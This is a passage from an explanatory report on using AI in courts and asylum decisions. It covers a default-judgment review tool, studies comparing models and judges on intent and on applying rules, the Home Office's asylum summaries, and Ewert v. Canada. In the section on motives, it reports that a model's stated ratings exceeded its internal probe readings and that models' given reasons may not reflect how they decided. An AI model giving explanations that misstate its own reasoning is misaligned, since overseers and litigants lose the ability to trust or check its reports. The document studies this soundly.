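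The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained research assistants independently assessed each legal requirement, and the majority view counted as correct. Major defects, such as a debt too old to sue on, should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases. Another 10% contained inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. The court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Staff had about four minutes for each case.

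The team then built a tool that retrieves the pages that seem relevant to each requirement. A language model selects relevant quotations and tables from those pages, and ordinary software searches for each one in the original file. The software discards any it cannot find and replaces the rest with exact copies. The model then writes an explanation and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages. This makes an invented quotation very unlikely, but the model can still misread a real one or may not receive the page that matters.

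The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 25.9% less time.

On the requirement with the most defects, which concerned the last payment, the tool reduced false alarms more than missed defects. The plaintiff had to state the payment's date, support it with evidence and sue within four years of it. In each group, 32 of the 204 case reviews had a defect on this point. Students without the tool caught 29 of the 32 defects, a recall of 0.91, and students with it caught 31, a recall of 0.97. The unaided students raised about 71 objections, including 42 false alarms, so their precision (the share of objections that were correct) was 0.41.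 The aided students raised about 54 objections, including 23 false alarms, so their precision was 0.57.

The same calculation for three other requirements gives quite different results:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught alone | Caught with tool | False alarms alone | False alarms with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
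| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |

For three of the four requirements, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. That saves the court and the plaintiff time, but it does little for a defendant who needs someone to notice a defect in the claim. The tool helped defendants most on the amount requested, where the students caught six more defects, but overall accuracy hardly changed because false alarms also rose by five. A court testing such a tool should therefore count missed defects and false alarms separately. The numbers are small, so a difference of one or two defects means little.

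The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they did slightly better with it than it did alone. But for several requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. The designers added links to the evidence to discourage this, but the experiment could not show how much the links helped, because no group used the tool without them. Still, showing the evidence seems better than only summarising it. The researchers cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

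The results may not carry over fully to a working court. Experienced staff might use the tool better than students, or come to trust it too much after months of sound advice. The unaided students also had a checklist and more time than court staff get, which probably made their results harder to improve on. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court itself. Changing the defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender made almost no difference to the tool's accuracy.

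A more basic limit is that every question in the experiment had an answer in the file. The reviewers had to find a date, an address or an amount, and no requirement concerned intent. In the invented case, such a tool could help the adjudicator confirm when the man sent each message and find the Arabic original of the third. It could also collect evidence of what he knew about his former partner's fears, but no quotation in the file would settle whether he realised that she could take the two angry messages as threats of violence.

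## Judging intent and the justice of applying a rule

The file in the invented case cannot settle what the man meant by his three messages, or whether it would be just to apply a rule to him strictly if the result seemed too harsh. Researchers have put both kinds of question to people and to language models, usually by giving them the same short story. Most of these stories have no provably right answer, so the experiments are better at showing how people and models differ than which of them to trust.

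### Explaining why someone acted

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about Stephan, who works for an insurance company and learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet, reports it inside the company, goes to the regulator or tells a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people each read one version and wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Wu and Shi gave the same versions to Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model whose internal workings outsiders can inspect, and had it complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version.

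Between 8.5% and 16.3% of the people's answers, depending on the version, named a hostile motive, such as wanting to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Only 0% to 1% of the model's completions did. The completions also mentioned duty less often than the people's answers, and a wish to help others more often. When Stephan reported the matter inside the company, 87% of completions said he was concerned for others, compared with 49% of the people's answers. But when he kept quiet, every completion gave self-interest as a motive, while 81% of people did.

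The researchers then added one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and a hostile motive appeared in 55% to 93% of the model's completions. Adding a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair instead left the figure between 0% and 7%, so the extra text alone did not cause the change. The model seems to attribute malice readily only when the text gives a reason for it, whereas some people suspect malice without one.

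This is awkward for a court because the parties decide most of what goes into the file. A prosecutor in a threat case will usually include evidence of a grudge because it helps prove the charge. In the invented case, the two angry messages could have the same effect as the grudge sentence. A model that reads them first may read the third message as hostile too, while a model that sees only the Arabic endearment may see only affection. Wu and Shi did not test legal files, so applying their result here is a guess. They also had no human answers to the version with the grudge, so we don't know whether the model reacts to a grudge more strongly than people do.

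### What the model registers and what it reports

The model may detect the malice but leave it out because it learned in training not to mention it. Wu and Shi tested this with a second story, in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The model answered as a series of simulated respondents, each with a given age, gender and student status, and rated statements such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others" from 1 to 6.

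A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. To learn which patterns in the numbers correspond to which motive, the researchers used 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. From these they fitted a linear probe for each motive, which is a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a score for that motive. They applied the probe at the point where the model was about to give its rating, and then compared the two. On the scale they used, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposite motive. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud to the authorities, the results were:

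| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harming the colleague | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the differences between the model's ratings and the internal readings were small enough to be chance, so the ratings did not appear to conceal anything. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the internal readings. The probe could detect hostility, as shown when the story stated outright that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt and the internal reading for hostility rose to between 0.90 and 1.01.

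If this is right, telling a model to be frank will not make it better at detecting malice, because it is not withholding anything. Its praise of someone's sense of duty also deserves some suspicion, because that praise may go further than the model's own processing of the text supports. Wu and Shi also changed the model's internal numbers directly. Pushing them towards hostility raised the hostility ratings to the human level but also increased the model's overestimate of concern for others. No single adjustment reproduced the human pattern.

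One reason for caution is that both stories are about whistleblowers, whom a model may have learned to judge favorably. The probe detects only one kind of pattern and could miss information that the model stores in another form. The researchers could examine the internal workings of only one small model, although four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also rated the whistleblower who reported as less hostile and more concerned for others than people did. Most importantly, nothing shows that the people were right. Stephan is fictional, so nobody can check his motives, and readers who suspect a whistleblower of revenge may be perceptive or cynical.

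A motive is also different from the mental state that a threat law requires. A man who wants his partner back may have no hostile motive, but he is still reckless if he realises that she could take his message as a threat of violence and sends it anyway. An AI summary that describes him as "seeking reconciliation" may be accurate without showing whether he was reckless.

### Judges, bad outcomes and bad people

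People also struggle to judge intent. In principle, whether someone meant to cause harm does not depend on how much harm followed. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, tested whether the severity of the harm affects how professional judges assess intent. They chose French judges because professionals decide nearly all criminal trials in France.

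In one experiment, 32 judges read about a mayor whose adviser tells him that a new road would harm the environment. The mayor replies that he doesn't care about the environment and has the road built. In the mild version, the construction disturbs some animals for a while, and in the severe version, the animals die. The judges agreed more strongly in the severe version that the mayor had harmed the environment intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both. In another experiment, 36 judges also distinguished between good and bad side effects when deciding what was intentional.

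Research described in *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) suggests how this happens. Observers inferred more carelessness from the same act when the harm was severe, and they also wanted a heavier penalty even after the researchers controlled for that inference. An adjudicator may therefore believe she is assessing what the defendant knew when she is partly reacting to the harm to the victim.

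The main reply came from Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*. They suspected that some judges had seen no harm in briefly disturbing a few animals, and therefore no harm that the mayor could have caused intentionally. They gave the same story to 80 advanced law students in Germany, who rated the mayor's intent from 1 to 7, averaging 4.20 for the mild version and 4.95 for the severe one. After they removed five students who had said the environment was not harmed, the mild average rose to 4.50 and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among 80 people without legal training, the gap was twice as large, at 4.48 against 6.00, and removing the one person who saw no harm made no difference.

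Prochownik and colleagues also point out that German law can treat a harm as intentional if the person foresaw it without wanting it. American law distinguishes purpose from knowledge more sharply, so a judge's use of "intentional" may partly reflect her legal system. The mayor's story has a further weakness. His adviser predicts the outcome correctly each time, so in the severe version the mayor knowingly accepts a worse result, and a judge might reasonably infer more about his state of mind from that. The French finding is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that judges get intent wrong. The samples were small, and the judges were volunteers.

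A finding about character may matter more for the invented case. Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* reports five experiments, with 1,446 people in total, about company directors who caused a harmful side effect. Participants judged morally bad directors to have acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than morally good ones. Legal professionals did the same. The severity of the outcome had only limited and inconsistent effects, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the French study.

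The two angry messages are good evidence of the relationship at the time and of what the man had reason to know about his former partner's fears. But they also make him look unpleasant, which may improperly make the adjudicator more likely to think he meant the worst by an ambiguous sentence.

The evidence doesn't show that judges find too much intent and models too little, so an adjudicator can't count on one to correct the other. Models favor innocent explanations only when the file contains no evidence of a grudge, and the file in a threat case usually does. Given angry messages and a terrified victim, the judge and the model could easily both find too much intent, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

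### Federal judges and GPT in the same cases

Applying a rule raises a different problem, because a clear rule can still produce a result that seems wrong. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied whether a precedent, which they describe as weak, supported the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways.

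Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which the judges upheld the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never the defendant's character. When researchers ran the same experiment on 91 students from elite American law schools, the students instead followed the law and ignored sympathy for the defendant, according to *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

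In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal and compared its decisions with those of the 31 judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, as with the students. They tried to make it act more like a judge, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy or asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. In their post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Claude drafted and they edited, they report that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

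Posner and Saran later used GPT-5 to repeat another experiment, on choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute that involves more than one state. In the original, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case. The researchers varied the states where the court sat, the accident happened and the parties lived, as well as which party was more sympathetic. Some judges had to apply a firm rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply a standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute governs.

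GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, and the judges in 52%. The choice was mainly between the laws of two states, so 52% is not much better than chance. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, adds that some of the judges made plain mistakes about the facts or the law.

The 100% figure needs some care because a model given the same materials many times will tend to give the same answer. A hundred correct runs are therefore closer to one correct judgment repeated than to a hundred judges agreeing. The researchers could also work out the answer to the question in advance. GPT-5's success is good evidence that a model can apply a technical rule to agreed facts, which is useful to a court, but it is little evidence of how well a model would decide whether a man realised that his message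 was frightening.

### Models that follow whichever instruction they receive

Neither of these experiments made weighing a rule against a fair result the model's main task. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments that tested this directly, with about 50,000 decisions in all. They used short stories in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and with legal professionals, including judges.

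People tended to balance law and justice, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in their decisions and in their reasoning, and those told to decide according to justice disregarded the rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for a party or to predict what a judge would do, which differs a little from Posner and Saran's experience with GPT-4o, but they remained much more rigid than people.

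All three models are now old, and newer ones may balance better, but the lesson about the instruction is more lasting. If "apply the law" and "do justice" produce opposite answers to the same case, whoever writes the prompt has made much of the decision. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that making a simulated judge formalist, highly empathetic or impatient changed the substance of the ruling as well as its tone. A court administration that gives a drafting tool a hidden instruction to "apply the law strictly" may therefore be influencing cases it will never read.

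The choice of model can matter just as much. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Each model was very consistent, but a judge who consulted GPT-5 would have received the opposite advice from one who consulted Claude. A model's consistency is therefore no sign that its answer is right.

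Katz and Zamir also found that models vary far less than people from one answer to the next. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports the same about judgements of what is reasonable. The models tracked the average human answer fairly well, but on a few questions the averages were far apart. On one about immigration detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons.

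The missing spread of opinion matters in a threat case. If the adjudicator asks a model how people would take "You will regret leaving me", she may get the typical reading without learning that a third of people would disagree. Asking a hundred times would not help, because she would mostly get the same answer. The disagreement may be the most important fact for a defendant, since it bears on whether he must have realised how his words would sound.

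### Error or proper discretion

Some readers of these experiments conclude that judges are unreliable and that a model would treat people more equally. They argue that litigants in identical positions should get the same result, and that people cannot plan their affairs if the result depends on whether the judge likes them. On this reading, the law students and the models did the job correctly, and the judges have learned bad habits from experience.

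Posner and Saran take nearly the opposite view. They suggest that experienced judges know when following precedent strictly would be unjust, and that departing from it is part of the job. In his lecture, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. He also argued that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges' decisions. If he is right, a model that writes like a judge may still decide cases differently.

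The case for discretion is strongest where the law provides it. A standard such as "most significant relationship" requires judgement, and Posner and Saran accept that a decision they count as an error may be a legitimate use of such a standard. Criminal sentencing usually leaves room for mercy. A contract may be enforceable even though insisting on it would be cruel. Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes related experiments in which people sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship, while GPT-4o almost never agreed to share a loss.

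The two experiments with federal judges are too weak as evidence of judicial wisdom to support this argument. In the choice-of-law study, Klerman and Spamann found no bias towards the more sympathetic party, so the judges' departures from the law do not look like compassion for a particular person. Judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to follow the older, rigid rule instead, which is hard to describe as discretion. However, the 2021 working-paper version reports that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it, which may reflect a general belief that injured people should be paid in full.

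The judges in the war crimes study were not necessarily wrong to ignore the precedent, because it was weak. But the defendant's character apparently swayed them, and their reasons did not mention it. A party can appeal against a stated reason but cannot answer one that the judge leaves out. Discretion is easier to defend if the judge can cite the law that permits it and is willing to write down the fact that persuaded her. By that test, the war crimes decisions look more like bias than wisdom, although 31 judges are too few to settle the matter.

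Models would not necessarily be more candid. Posner warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Wu and Shi's ratings for duty were well above the internal readings, which is a small example of that gap. A well-written explanation gives the adjudicator an argument to test, but it is poor evidence of how the system reached its answer.

Some arguments for human judgement do not depend on accuracy. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, observes that we would accept surgery as successful whether a person or a robot performed it, but law may be different. Its authority may rest on people deliberating and making moral judgements in the first person, so a machine's ruling could be identical to a judge's and still lack something. Avery treats this as an open question, and someone who cares mainly about correct results will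 not be convinced. But the argument fits the older rule against delegation that the Quebec Superior Court applied in 2026, and it gives the adjudicator a reason to weigh the case herself even if the software improves.

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* argues that, over time, AI in courts will encourage a move from discretionary moral judgement towards "codified justice", because efficiency and the appearance of impartiality are attractive. A judge who sees a strict, tidy draft every day may come to regard her own hesitation as a mistake. This is still speculation, but it is a good reason to consider what the rule requires separately from whether the result is just.

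An adjudicator can do that by asking a model only what the rule requires and what exceptions it allows, and then checking the answer as she would any other statement of law. If she also wants help with the justice of the case, she can ask for the best argument on each side and treat the answers like two lawyers' briefs. She should not ask the model for a balanced decision, because the evidence suggests that the balance will depend on how she words the question.

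### A procedure for findings of intent

For intent, the evidence supports letting the AI system find facts and suggest explanations, but not choose between those explanations. The adjudicator first writes down the mental state the law requires and what that state must be about. In an American threat case, the law requires at least that the defendant was aware that others could regard his words as threatening violence. Findings that he was angry or knew the recipient was upset are relevant, but neither is the same as that awareness.

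She then lists the facts that support each level of intent, with the page of the record where each appears and when the man learned of it. She should include only facts, so "his phone shows that he opened her reply" belongs on the list and "he ignored her distress" does not. The time matters because he can only have taken account of what he knew when he pressed send. An AI tool can help assemble the list, provided she checks every entry against the original. Date order is safest because the order of the evidence can affect a model's answer.

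Next she looks for the best explanation of the same facts that leads to a different level of intent. She should try to find one herself before she has the system argue against her provisional view, with page references. If she is inclined to acquit, she asks it for the best case that the defendant did have the required intent. She cannot decide the case on an explanation that relies on something outside the record.

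A model's reading can change a lot when the text includes a grudge, so she should check who supplied the evidence of hostility and whether the rest of the correspondence is in the file. She should also leave words such as "threat", "victim" and "stalker" out of her request, because they suggest which answer is expected.

The judge then decides, without asking the system which inference is more likely. In a criminal case the prosecution has to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so she cannot convict if the facts still support a reasonable inference that the defendant lacked the required intent. In a civil case she usually has to decide only which account is more probable. Communities differ in how much weight they give to intent when they judge an act, but she has to base her verdict on the mental state the law requires.

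Before she signs, she can test her finding for the two human errors described above. She first asks whether she would still find that the man knew what he was doing if the same message had caused no distress. She then asks whether she would find the same of a likeable person who had sent it with the same history and information. If her finding changes in either case, she needs to identify a fact about the man's state of mind that justifies the change and include it in her reasons.

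### The angry messages

Suppose an interpreter has confirmed the translations. On Monday evening the man writes, "You will regret leaving me." Twenty minutes later his former partner replies, "Stop, you're frightening me," and his phone shows that he opened the reply. On Tuesday evening he writes, "I'm outside your work. You can't hide from me." On Wednesday he sends the endearment. Nothing in the record suggests he has ever been violent to her.

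The adjudicator takes the messages one at a time. Monday's message could mean that he will hurt her or that she will miss him. He had not yet heard that she was frightened, and he had no history of violence from which he would have known how she might read it. The adjudicator would find it difficult to conclude beyond reasonable doubt that he was aware she could take it as a threat of violence. A previous assault would change that, because he would then have known why she might fear another.

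Tuesday's message is more serious. She first has to decide whether it conveyed a threat of violence at all, or only an unwelcome visit. If she decides that it did convey a threat, her notes on his state of mind might look like this:

| Level of intent | Facts that support it | Strongest rival inference |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: he wanted her to take it as a threat | He went to her workplace and wrote "You can't hide from me" | He wanted to force a conversation that she was avoiding |
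| Knowledge: he was practically certain that she would | He had read her reply the night before | After earlier quarrels she had complained and then agreed to meet, and he expected the same again |
| Recklessness: he was aware that she could, and sent it anyway | He had read her reply, and he then told her that he was nearby | He thought his despair had frightened her, and it did not occur to him that she might fear violence |

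The explanation that rivals purpose fits all the facts, so the prosecution has probably not proved that he wanted to frighten her. The explanation that rivals knowledge depends on whether the phone contains those earlier quarrels, which the adjudicator can check. The explanation that rivals recklessness is the weakest. A man who has just read that he is frightening a woman has had a clear warning of how she might react if he then writes that he is outside and she can't hide. The adjudicator could reasonably find him reckless about Tuesday's message unless his own evidence raises a real doubt.

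An AI system that read the whole file might well go further and conclude from the angry messages that he intended to terrify her. The adjudicator would then ask it for the most plausible explanation in which he did not. The adjudicator could discard an unsupported answer that he was probably joking, but would have evidence to weigh if the system found a message from the previous spring showing that he had waited outside her office and they had gone to dinner.

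Wednesday's endearment suggests that he wanted her back, which makes it less likely that he acted with purpose on Tuesday. It does little to rebut recklessness, because he could have wanted a reconciliation and still realised that he was frightening her. The endearment is unlikely to count as a threat. Even if he meant it sarcastically, sarcasm is not necessarily a threat of violence, and there is no evidence in the record that he foresaw the mistranslation.

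Suppose she convicts him over Tuesday's message and the statute sets a minimum of six months in jail. She may think this too harsh for a man who was reckless for one evening and did not want to cause fear. A model may well recommend six months if she tells it to apply the statute, but it may recommend a lighter sentence that the statute forbids if she tells it to do justice. She needs to find out whether the law allows an exception. If it does, she can weigh his recklessness, his former partner's fear and the effect of jail, and explain why the exception applies. If it doesn't, she has to impose the minimum, though she can say in her reasons that she considers it unjust.

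## Judging cultural context

The adjudicator could judge the intent behind the two angry messages only because she trusted the English translation and her own sense of what such words mean between former partners. Either can be wrong when the people in a case come from a community she does not know. Cultural meaning can get lost when someone translates or shortens a statement, when someone judges the speaker by how he looks and sounds, or when a court relies on a tool that its makers tested on other groups.

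### Translation and demeanour

In October 2017 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post. He had posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning", and Facebook's software translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them". The police questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake. Attackers in the region have used vehicles as weapons, so the photo probably made the false caption easier to believe. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Translation software has improved a great deal since then, but having someone who read Arabic check the original caption would have prevented the arrest.

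Demeanour can mislead a judge even when the translation is sound. In *Iao v. Gonzales* (2005), an American appeals court sent back the asylum claim of a Chinese woman who said she practised Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Judge Richard Posner listed faults that the court kept finding in such cases, including insensitivity to how hard it is to judge credibility from the demeanour of someone from a remote culture. A witness who looks at the floor may be lying, ashamed or showing respect, and a judge who doesn't know the manners of the witness's culture is mostly guessing which.

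An averted gaze cannot affect an AI summary of a transcript, which is a small advantage. But a transcript also omits tone, so a bitter joke may look like a sincere statement.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, makes the first decision on asylum claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes tests of a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In two eight-week pilots in 2024, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes less on average with the tool, a saving of 32%.

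Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office found no sign that the remaining summaries made decisions better or worse. This finding is reassuring only about summaries that a specialist has approved, because the pilot did not test what caseworkers do with bad ones. Interviewees said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what influences them. The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure critics often repeat. Only 26 people answered the survey, so 23% is about six people.

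The pilot was too small to test whether outcomes varied across all groups of claimants. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by a British digital rights organisation, points out that nobody has published the errors by nationality or language. This matters because a summary can easily omit the detail needed to understand a statement. Suppose a claimant says that soldiers took his brother, and later that he has no brothers. He explains that people at home call a close cousin "brother". If a summary keeps both statements but omits the explanation, he appears to contradict himself and may lose his claim. The pilot summaries did not say where in the transcript each point came from, so a caseworker could not easily trace the problem.

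The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. In a second review of 56 summaries, 30 failed, or about 15% of the original 203. Open Rights Group regards both figures as significantly worse than the pilot's 9%. They may be, but the Home Office may not have used the same standard in the pilot and the later checks, and it is unclear how it chose the 203 summaries.

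The later standard also seems to miss the kind of error in the "brother" example. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office's explanation of its marking form, under which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores badly on factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this does not make it fail. The true share of summaries with serious omissions could therefore be higher than 22%.

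Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in those four months, so the specialists checked roughly 0.3% of them. In the pilot they had checked every summary. The main safeguard now is the caseworker. The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). Alsherif and Deen object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers do not have to verify the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

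Illingworth adds that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that they rely on the summary instead. This slightly overstates the case, since a good outline can help someone read a long document faster. But the Home Office did not measure how closely caseworkers read, so it cannot be sure that they can save the full 23 minutes and still check the transcript fully.

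The claimant could often spot a misunderstood custom in the AI summary at once. He is allowed to correct the record of his interview, but he cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell him that it used AI. Showing him the summary before the decision would be an easy way to catch such errors, if someone translated it for him.

No court has settled whether the Home Office's use of these tools is lawful. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the tools suspended, cites a legal opinion the group commissioned in March 2026. The opinion concluded that their use was probably unlawful, partly because claimants may be unable to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that the opinion could help applicants to challenge decisions. In October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's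 OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the borders inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them to navigate interview records and policy. The EU's AI Act lists some asylum tools as high-risk, but it does not bind the Home Office.

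### Human decision-makers

The people who read these summaries also make many mistakes. According to ECRE's *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom*, Britain's National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025. The United Nations refugee agency traced many of the problems to interviews in which officers did not clear up inconsistencies or establish key facts. If an officer never asks which brother an applicant means, the answer may be missing from both the transcript and any summary of it. Of the 14,117 appeals that judges decided in 2025, 39.5% succeeded, though an appeal can also succeed because of new evidence.

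Tuckett (2026) gives some of the reasons in *An inspection of asylum casework*. The Home Office wanted at least 75% of interviews and decisions to reach one of its top two quality scores, but its main decision-making units had missed this target for more than two years. Managers had concentrated on output, lowered entry standards during rushed recruitment and shortened training. The 42% error rate for decisions and the 22% failure rate for summaries measure different work, so they cannot be compared directly. But the error rate for decisions shows that removing the AI tool would not leave claimants with careful, culturally informed readers.

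Asylum outcomes in the United States depend heavily on which judge hears the case. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. A 2016 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found large differences between judges after allowing for factors such as nationality and legal representation. These studies show that human review does not guarantee consistent judgments, but they do not establish which judges were right or how much of the gap came from misreading other cultures.

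Appeals may not fully correct a misreading either. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that British immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases, summarise the evidence and list disputed issues. They are not allowed to use it for analysis. If the caseworker's refusal letter treats "brother" as a contradiction, a summary of the appeal file may list it as an issue but omit the explanation that would resolve it. The judges can also use Copilot to look for evidence that a draft decision has not addressed, which could recover the missing explanation.

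### *Ewert v. Canada*

The makers of a tool may have tested it mostly on people unlike the person before the court. Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used five psychological and statistical tools to assess him and other inmates, one to detect psychopathy and four to estimate the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Results from some of them counted in decisions about his security level, parole and escorted trips outside prison. The tools had been developed and tested on mostly non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that no research had shown they were valid for Indigenous prisoners.

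The trial judge relied on Stephen Hart, a psychologist who thought it more likely than not that the tools worked differently for Indigenous people. Hart could not say whether the effect was slight or severe. The prison service had known about the concern since 2000 but had not researched it.

The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges disagreed. A statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. The majority held that the service had breached this duty by continuing to use the tools, despite long-standing and credible doubts, without checking that they were valid for Indigenous offenders. The ruling in effect made the prison service, rather than the prisoner,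 responsible for checking the tools' validity.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed, partly because there was no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous inmates. The two dissenting judges thought that the statute required only accurate records, including records of test scores, and that he should have challenged the decisions made about him. The Court declared that the correctional service had broken the law. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), a plain-language summary by court staff, explains that Ewert would still have to apply for judicial review of any particular decision. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* credits the Court with requiring transparent documentation and continuous monitoring, but the Court's order was limited to that declaration.

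Researchers then did some of the missing work. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a 2019 study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. The study tested Static-99R, a version of one of Ewert's five tools, and the related Static-2002R. The table gives each tool's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people by risk, over ten years.

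| Tool | AUC, Indigenous men | AUC, white men | Predicted rates for Indigenous men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | 0.66 | 0.72 | Close to the actual rates |
| Static-2002R | 0.61 | 0.72 | Too high |

The researchers concluded that the evidence supports using Static-99R, but not Static-2002R, for Indigenous men. The ten-year test of Static-2002R included only 101 Indigenous men, so its result could change with more data. The two tools are closely related, and nobody could have known without testing which would work for this group. The findings support the majority's approach and also show that a tool built mainly on one population can sometimes work acceptably for another.

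The prison service moved slowly. Indigenous Watchdog reproduces a recommendation for 2019–20 that the service respond publicly to the ruling and hire outside experts to validate all the tools it uses with Indigenous offenders. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that studies published in 2023–24 found its Custody Rating Scale, which was not one of the five tools at issue in Ewert's case, valid for Indigenous men and women at intake. Seven years after the judgment, the service was still developing guidance to help staff consider an Indigenous prisoner's social history.

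*Ewert* binds only Canada's prison service, but a court elsewhere can apply its reasoning when buying a language model. A vendor's error rate for summaries of English files is weak evidence of the error rate for files translated from Levantine Arabic. The court should ask for figures on the languages and communities it deals with, and if the vendor has none, the court should run its own tests before relying on the tool.

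### Dialect

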